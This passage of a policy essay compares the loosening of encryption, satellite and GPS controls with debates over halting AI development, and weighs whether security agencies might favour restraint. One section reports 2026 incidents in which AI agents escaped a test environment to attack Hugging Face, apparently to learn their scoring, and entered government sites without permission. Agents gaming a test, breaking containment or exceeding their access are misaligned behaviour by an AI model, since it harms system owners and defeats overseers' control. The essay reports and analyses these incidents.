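The dates suggest that foreign supply mattered a great deal. In the late 1990s Europeans learned details of Echelon, an American-led eavesdropping network, and many suspected it of commercial spying. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now shared a reason to want more of it. In June 2000 they announced that they would end export controls among themselves and with close partners. The Clinton administration announced matching rules on 17 July, and the Bureau of Export Administration put them into effect that October, removing the 30-day wait for those countries.

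Most of the losses industry cited were forecasts, but companies used them to win votes in Congress. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. The administration announced its own liberalization before the full House could vote, which let it keep the power to tighten the rules again. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement in September, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

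Court rulings had a similar effect. The government avoided a final decision in Bernstein's case by changing the rules. Diffie and Landau think it feared that the Supreme Court would otherwise strike down controls on source code altogether. Nobody can separate the effect of this fear from that of the bill in Congress, because the administration faced both in the same months.

The intelligence agencies also had alternatives. They can often learn as much from who is talking to whom, and from where, as from the words themselves, and encryption doesn't hide that information. The rules of 2000 still restricted products for protecting national communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had also later weakened some commercial encryption in secret. The armed forces had their own reason to give way. They wanted to save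 money by buying ordinary commercial software, and needed companies to build good encryption into it.

Diffie and Landau describe the outcome both as "virtually complete capitulation" and as "a clever compromise". The second description seems closer, given what the agencies kept, and the compromise may also explain why the change lasted. The attacks of September 2001 did not reverse it, as Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption after the attacks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

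### Satellites went back under munitions rules

In 1996 Clinton also moved the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department to Commerce. That February a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed just after launch, and Loral's engineers helped investigate the failure. When this became a scandal in 1998, many in Congress feared the engineers had taught China how to build more reliable missiles. A defense authorization act that October returned commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list, effective in March 1999. Because the change was in a statute, no president could undo it without Congress.

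American manufacturers lost market share in the years that followed. Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012), by lawyers whose firm advises exporters, says the controls "drastically eroded" the American share of the world market. Industry groups often quoted a fall in the American share of satellite exports from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. European companies advertised satellites free of American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets without US approval.

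These figures exaggerate what the controls did on their own. The comparison begins four years before the 1998 act took effect, so it includes any decline that had already started. The telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001 also reduced demand, and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers. The market is also small. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year, two orders change a country's share by ten percentage points. In a survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost sales to the controls between 2003 and 2006, but the companies estimated this themselves and wanted the rules changed.

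In 2009, Congress asked the executive branch to assess the risk of loosening satellite export controls. The Satellite Industry Association welcomed an interim report in 2011 that called the risk manageable. The Departments of Defense and State released the final report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, in April 2012. Gregory Schulte, a Pentagon official, said in the Department of Defense's *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls* that his colleagues had gone through the list "item by item, technology by technology". According to beSpacific's *DOD Announces Release of Report*, the two departments concluded that most communications satellites and the less capable observation satellites could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security, and they asked Congress to give the president back the power to decide. Defense Daily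 reported that some satellite technologies had gone from military to mostly civilian use over the previous 15 years.

Congress agreed to relax the satellite controls in a defense act signed in January 2013, though it kept the ban on exports to China. The new rules took effect in November 2014. Congress had imposed the controls within months of the scandal breaking but took more than 14 years to relax them. By contrast, the president could loosen the encryption rules whenever he chose, because they were not set by statute.

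### GPS

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a feature called selective availability. President Clinton's 1996 GPS policy required officials to review the feature every year from 2000. After the first review, and on the defense secretary's recommendation, he switched it off at midnight on 1 May 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate (Clinton, 2000, in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). As the White House (2000) told reporters, the military could now block the signal in a single region, so it no longer had to degrade it worldwide. Clinton said the aim was to let "new GPS applications" emerge (White House, 2000, in *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*). Drivers, farmers and eventually smartphone users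 came to rely on GPS.

### More sales and faster development

Each technology gained a larger market when it left security control, and more sales fund more development. If export controls block the 55% of a software company's potential sales that are abroad, the company has to fund its next version from the other 45%. When the controls end, it can spend more than twice as much on development without raising its prices. It can also hire foreign engineers and learn from foreign customers.

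It is hard to say how much of the later growth came from the rule change. Encryption was spreading before 2000, which was one reason the government gave up, and the internet would have increased demand for it under any rules. The evidence from GPS is clearer because accuracy improved overnight. But the end of security control did not lead anyone to build less in any of these cases.

Persuading governments to stop treating AI as a security matter would not by itself slow it down. It would remove one argument against a halt, the fear of disarming while a rival does not, but companies would still want to sell better models. If the government treated AI as it came to treat encryption, it would presumably also allow more advanced chips to be sold to China, and Chinese developers could train larger models sooner.

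Supporters of a halt would not get one by putting AI under the kind of security control once applied to encryption. Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for about 40 years. The controls slowed only commercial use, however, and the NSA kept developing strong ciphers for the government throughout. A similar policy for AI would keep the best models from the public while training continued in secret, which could reduce misuse but would do little about loss of control.

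Desecuritization could still help less directly, for example by making public debate easier. The 13 members of the 1996 panel with access to classified material concluded that the public could settle the main questions about encryption without it. If the same is true of AI, Congress can debate a halt without waiting for a secret briefing, and officials have less excuse for keeping tests of dangerous models secret.

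Scientific exchange would also be easier. Researchers in the United States and China could compare evidence on whether anyone can control more capable models, and they would not have to worry that they were exporting a weapon. A joint halt would need that shared evidence. The drawback is that a technique for understanding a model can often help to improve it.

The third possibility is ordinary regulation. Governments keep unsafe drugs and aircraft off the market without claiming that a foreign enemy is involved, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. But such rules do not appear automatically when security agencies give up control. No safety regulator took over encryption in 2000, and there was little need for one, because wider use made most people safer. For AI, Congress would have to write the rules and choose an agency to enforce them. It could do so while the security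 agencies were still involved, but opponents would find it harder to dismiss every rule as helping China once those agencies had left.

### Where AI differs

Companies have owned frontier AI from the start, whereas governments at first nearly monopolized encryption and the military built GPS, so officials could release both to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell their models around the world. Desecuritizing AI would therefore widen its market less than it did for encryption, except in chips. Those sales also mean that the industry opposing restrictions is already large. Computer companies took most of the 1990s to defeat encryption controls that had existed since the Cold War, whereas AI companies would be resisting new limits on a business they already run.

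AI models also spread differently from encryption. The 1996 panel thought that export controls could slow the spread of encryption products but could not contain the knowledge behind them, and a competent programmer could write a strong cipher from published descriptions. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, so publishing the method does not let everyone build one. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that customers use the leading American models remotely. A company can therefore switch a model off, which nobody could do to copies of PGP.

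A control can still fail if foreign suppliers offer similar technology. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. The argument is strongest for abilities that Chinese open-weight models already have. It applies to the newest American models only once Chinese developers catch up, which takes months. In the 1990s, buyers of encryption could often find an equally strong foreign product immediately.

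AI developers would also have a weaker case in court than Bernstein had. He won because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, so a judge who accepted Bernstein's argument could still let the government license them. A halt in training would raise a different question, because a company running chips in a data center has not yet published anything.

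The 1996 panel could recommend wider use of encryption partly because the damage would be limited. The NSA would lose some intelligence but could look for it elsewhere. If campaigners for a halt are right about superintelligence, wider and faster development could do far more harm, and no security agency has an alternative method for dealing with it.

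## Whether national security institutions could come to favor restraint

The NSA could tolerate wider use of encryption because it had other ways to gather intelligence, and Nixon's advisers could give up germ weapons because they had nuclear ones. In 1969 the defense secretary asked for the review that ended the American germ weapons program. Something similar could happen with AI if security officials came to see uncontrolled systems as a danger to the state. The table below compares the nine cases by the threat people named, the substitute the state had, who stood to lose from a change, whether anyone could check the rival's conduct, and what kind of stop resulted.

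| Case | Threat named | Substitute | Who stood to lose | Could anyone check the rival? | Kind of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI Manhattan Project, 2024** | China's lead | Private developers already ahead of China | Would-be contractors | Poorly | None; Congress never set up the program |
| **Developers citing China, from 2025** | China's lead | Federal rules instead of state ones | Developers | Released models, yes; training, hardly | None |
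| **Renamed safety institutes, 2025** | Misuse and, in Washington, rivals' AI | Testing by the NSA | Outsiders who relied on published tests | Partly, by testing released Chinese models | None |
| **Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026** | A supplier's limits on use | Other companies' models | Anthropic | Not at issue | The military dropped one supplier |
| **Export order, June 2026** | Foreign access to hacking tools | Other American models | Anthropic and its customers | Not at issue | Two finished models withdrawn for up to 18 days |
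| **Proposals to slow down, 2026** | AI itself and China's lead | Current models and a lead of some months | Developers and their investors | Roughly, from public releases | Voluntary delays at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **White House accord and US–China talks, 2026** | AI incidents and China's lead | None needed, as neither side gave up much | Hardly anyone | Weapons, hardly; large training runs, better | None |
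| **Biological weapons, 1969** | The weapon itself | Nuclear weapons | A small Army program | No | Weapons destroyed, offensive research ended |
| **Encryption, satellites and GPS, 1996–2014** | Foreign use of the technology | Other intelligence methods; regional jamming of GPS | Intelligence agencies | Partly, since foreign products were on sale | None; the technologies spread faster |

In the seven AI cases, no government stopped anyone from training a more capable model, and only developers delayed training. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department each acted against Anthropic while its American competitors went on selling similar models, and neither needed to know what China was doing.

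Biological weapons are the one case in which a government gave up a capability. Officials treated the weapon itself as a problem, and they had a good enough substitute to act without checking on the Soviet Union. But a substitute does not determine the direction of policy. In the 1990s, having one made officials more willing to let encryption spread.

The nine cases suggest that a security agency would be most likely to accept a halt if its leaders saw the next model as a danger to the agency's own work and thought current models would be adequate in the meantime. They cannot prove a general rule, because there are only nine and they were chosen for their contrasts.

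### How a race could endanger the state

Officials could want slower development for military reasons alone. An AI system that nobody controls could disrupt the networks commanders use to give orders. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, who ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. On nuclear weapons, they worried more about an accident than about an enemy. In the foreword, Philip Reiner and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write that military algorithms fail where the data is worst and the stakes are highest, which they give as part of the reason American policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

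Practitioners overwhelmingly support that policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 96% of them wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously. But a rule about launch decisions restricts how the military uses AI and does not limit what developers can train.

The second argument is that an enemy could steal the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that RAND had defined five levels of security for AI developers and that no company had yet reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs. Stopping a state would take the fourth or fifth. Suppose a new model gives the United States an advantage worth 10 units as long as only Americans have it, but does 15 units of harm if a hostile state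 steals it. Training the model is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is below 40%. A general who accepted those numbers would have a good reason to delay training until the developer improved its security, but not forever.

A race might also tempt a rival to attack first, which is the fear behind proposals for deterrence by sabotage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, presents differing views on how likely this is. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argues that competition makes companies cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

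The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all the defender's weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the plan in reality. The defender could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups build biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, a state that halted alone would keep its nuclear deterrent, so its payoff in the game of halting and racing would be more than 0.

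Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of deterrence by sabotage, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A Chinese leader who wrongly expected AGI to disarm his country might attack. Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. A slowdown that Chinese officials could observe would be a form of reassurance, but security agencies have much more practice at protecting and threatening than at reassuring.

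Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, recommends speeding up AI development to shorten what she thinks is the most dangerous period, the time before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She also argues that governments would be less likely to misjudge one another if they could see test results and the size of training runs. Her argument supports openness better than it supports speed, because governments could announce large training runs while slowing them down, and a halt that inspectors could confirm would also reduce the uncertainty. She accepts that a state that opens up alone may lose an advantage. A unilateral halt is difficult for the same reason.

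### The 2026 agent incidents

Until 2026 most of this concerned hypothetical systems. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Martin, who formerly helped run the Treasury Department's reviews of foreign investment for security risks, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology".

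OpenAI then looked for other incidents. In June one of its agents had got past access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that the company learned of the intrusion only in August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September.

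On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also interacted with American government sites in unexpected ways. One used login details it found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, and others shared public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on another site. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, found that an agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights office. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI did not consider any of these incidents a breach, and that the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases.

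The American incidents did little damage, but they were a new kind of security problem. Counterintelligence officers usually ask who ordered an intrusion and why, but nobody had ordered these. OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion only about two months after it happened.

The incidents are weaker evidence about superintelligence. They show that agents sometimes enter systems without permission while pursuing a task, and that developers' monitoring was poor, but not that an agent could take over a military network or resist a determined attempt to shut it down. Someone could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needed better-designed test environments rather than a halt to training.

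### How security officials responded

Company leaders responded to the incidents by calling for a slower pace. Politicians were divided. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, called the probing of government sites "another example of a loss of human control" and wanted developers to train models on human values. When a journalist asked President Trump in September whether he worried about human extinction, he said he worried about not winning, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

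Security agencies mostly treated the incidents as a problem of containment. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes guidance that the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Commerce Department's testing center CAISSI issued in October. They advised developers to:

- strengthen the barriers around test environments and monitor them from outside;
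- look for places where agents might leave notes for one another or communicate in secret;
- avoid relying on AI systems alone to supervise other AI systems;
- let independent auditors examine these controls;
- decide in advance when to take a model or test offline.

They also wanted senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This is the closest American security agencies have come to endorsing a stop for safety reasons. But the guidance is voluntary and leaves the decision to the company. It also concerns particular projects, so a company could follow all of it while continuing to train larger models.

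That month Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that the government was focused on "hardening those systems" that AI threatens, such as water and electricity. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). Prosecutors had just accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. Clayton said the case showed why winning the race was a matter of national security. The same case could also support delaying new models until OpenAI could protect them.

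After Amodei's September essay, Troy Meink, the civilian head of the Air Force, called AI a race the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. In June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, had described the abilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* reports. He then discussed adversaries stealing American technology and the CIA's own use of it. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons does not settle whether to build more of it, because governments have both raced to build such weapons and agreed to limit them.

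Clayton, Meink and Ratcliffe are political appointees who serve a president opposed to a slowdown, so their statements reveal little about what career officials think. Former officials can speak more freely. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that some of them warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally break into government systems. Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that somebody will eventually build any technology that can be built. He says an indefinite pause is impractical for anyone who holds that belief. The hope behind pacing, he says, is to gain time for safeguards.

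### What practitioners believe

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives a better idea of opinion below the most senior level. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the answers confidentially between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%, but 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

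They also favored caution over speed. *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), a Russian article about the survey, reports that 93% supported some form of regulation and 85% wanted oversight before models reached advanced capabilities. They gave these answers before the Hugging Face attack became public, so concern about losing control had already spread among security practitioners by then.

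Concern does not necessarily mean support for a halt, however. 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among their top three threats, while 39% included people gradually ceding control to AI. Only one in four thought an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was at least 10% likely. Most respondents therefore put the risk below both the 25% and the 10% tipping points in the game of halting and racing, too low for a state to halt even if it trusted its rival.

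The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of those who answered both questions rated the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they found acceptable. That figure includes people who rated the risk as exactly acceptable, so it does not show that most of them thought the risk was too high. The sample also included academics and technical experts, and was not a random selection of officials. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey. The answers may still be accurate, but a repeat with other funding would be more persuasive.

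Respondents believed that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of loss of control. An analyst who found such a sign could write a report, but no official would have the job of stopping a training run in response.

### Why security institutions might not turn

Security officials who plan for the worst case should in principle take loss of control seriously, since few cases are worse. But they are much better prepared to imagine what a hostile government might do. Intelligence agencies employ many people to study China and can describe its leaders, weapons and plans, while very few officials study whether an American model might escape its developers. The House intelligence committee warned in September that a failure of imagination about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001 (International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe*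 (2026)). But officials can respond to this warning by imagining more things China might do.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets the goal of an "AI-first" force and emphasizes the risk of not moving fast enough. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes both points approvingly. Commanders can usually explain how a late weapon would lose a battle, but they would find it much harder to describe how not training a model had prevented a disaster, because the disaster would never have occurred.

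Security agencies can also respond to danger by keeping AI secret and restricting who may use it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Secrecy can be sensible when the details would help attackers. But it also lets an agency manage a dangerous model without giving it up, so officials who believe a model is dangerous may still want to use it.

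The NSA went on testing Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, after the Pentagon banned the company's products. It used the model to find weaknesses in American military networks and to look for them in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that a recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament". The official was objecting to losing an existing model, which a halt in training would not take away. But an agency that gets this much use out of one model will probably want the next one too.

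Misuse of AI strengthens the demand for new models, because each attack becomes a reason to keep training if the best defense against hostile AI is better AI. On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies. The agents used familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but worked faster and attacked more targets, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA recommended ordinary defenses, such as repairing serious flaws first and practicing for an attack. Two weeks earlier Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, one from each party, had urged Clayton to get AI-powered defensive tools to banks, hospitals and utilities, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published.

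Finally, limits on rivals are easier for security officials to accept than limits on their own side. Export controls burden China and some American companies, but they don't require inspections of American military projects, as a joint halt would. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian systems are often nearly identical, so inspectors would have to see a great deal of both to know whether a state was complying, and would learn military and commercial secrets in the process.

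Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead. Leading states and companies would agree on watermarks, separate hardware or safety standards that made military AI recognizable. Companies would join to gain access to governments that bought only from members. Security agencies might prefer this to a halt, since it would help them monitor their rivals without limiting anyone's capabilities. Without such limits, however, it would do little about a civilian model that its developers could not control.

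### Military leaders and nuclear arms control

Military leaders have both supported and opposed limits on nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, opposed the treaty. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators he would probably have opposed it too if the government had not already signed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the condition that the government run an active program of underground tests, fund its weapons laboratories well, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and improve its detection of foreign tests. President Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty.

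The Joint Chiefs made a similar bargain in 1972, when they supported the first agreements to limit missiles and missile defenses but asked for new submarines and bombers. In 2010 the head of Strategic Command, General Kevin Chilton, supported the New START treaty partly because without it the United States would know less about Russian forces. Seven of his predecessors also endorsed the treaty. President Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex.

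Some officers went further. In 1996, two years after retiring as head of Strategic Command, General Lee Butler called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev negotiated deep cuts with the Americans at the 1986 Reykjavik summit while he was still chief of the Soviet general staff.

In 1963, 1972 and 2010, serving American commanders supported limits that they could check reasonably well, that left them with powerful forces, and that gave them something in return. A joint halt in AI training could meet these conditions. Satellites could monitor large data centers, the military would keep its current models, and Congress could fund better defenses and the use of existing models.

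In return for supporting a halt, the Joint Chiefs might ask for conditions like those of 1963: well-funded AI laboratories, continued research on smaller models, and data centers ready to resume large training runs at short notice. Each condition would make a halt easier for the military to accept, but would also make it easier to end. Most American nuclear tests took place after the 1963 treaty, because the military could continue testing underground. An AI halt that generals endorsed might likewise end the largest training runs while much of the research continued.

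### Signs of a turn

Supporters of a halt could easily mistake tougher language about AI from security officials for support. The best evidence of support would be officials accepting limits on their own side or spending money to make such limits work.

| Sign | Has it appeared by December 2026? | Closest development |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence assessment names loss of control as a leading threat | No clear American example | The British AI Security Institute's November warning to the prime minister |
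| A defense budget pays for verifying limits on training | None announced | Proposed Pentagon research on controlling AI |
| A security agency asks for power over training runs | No | The October guidance on when to take models and tests offline |
| Serving security leaders accept slower American progress | No | Support for caution among practitioners and retired officers |
| The United States and China announce large training runs to each other | No | The channel for warnings about AI incidents |

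The American intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment in March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the assessment treated AI as a central driver of power and strategic risk and called China "the most capable competitor". The British warning comes closest to the first sign, but it came from a scientific testing institute, not an intelligence agency.

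A request for power over training runs would be the most important of these signs, because an institution with that power could block a run. In Belfield's sketch of how this might work, a developer would tell the government about a large run in advance and submit a case that it was acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power stations do. Regulators could refuse permission if they found the evidence unconvincing, and enforce the refusal by denying the developer large numbers of advanced chips. He argued that security concerns, especially about cyber and biological weapons, had already driven the first rules on frontier AI, so they could plausibly lead to stronger ones.

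An agency might also ask to approve training runs so that it could direct them toward military needs, keep the results secret or favor a national project. Supporters of a halt should look at whether the rules would also apply to models trained for the government, and whether anyone outside the agency could see its decisions. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due by about 1 February 2027, and the next annual threat assessment will probably follow in the spring. Both will come late enough to cover the 2026 incidents.
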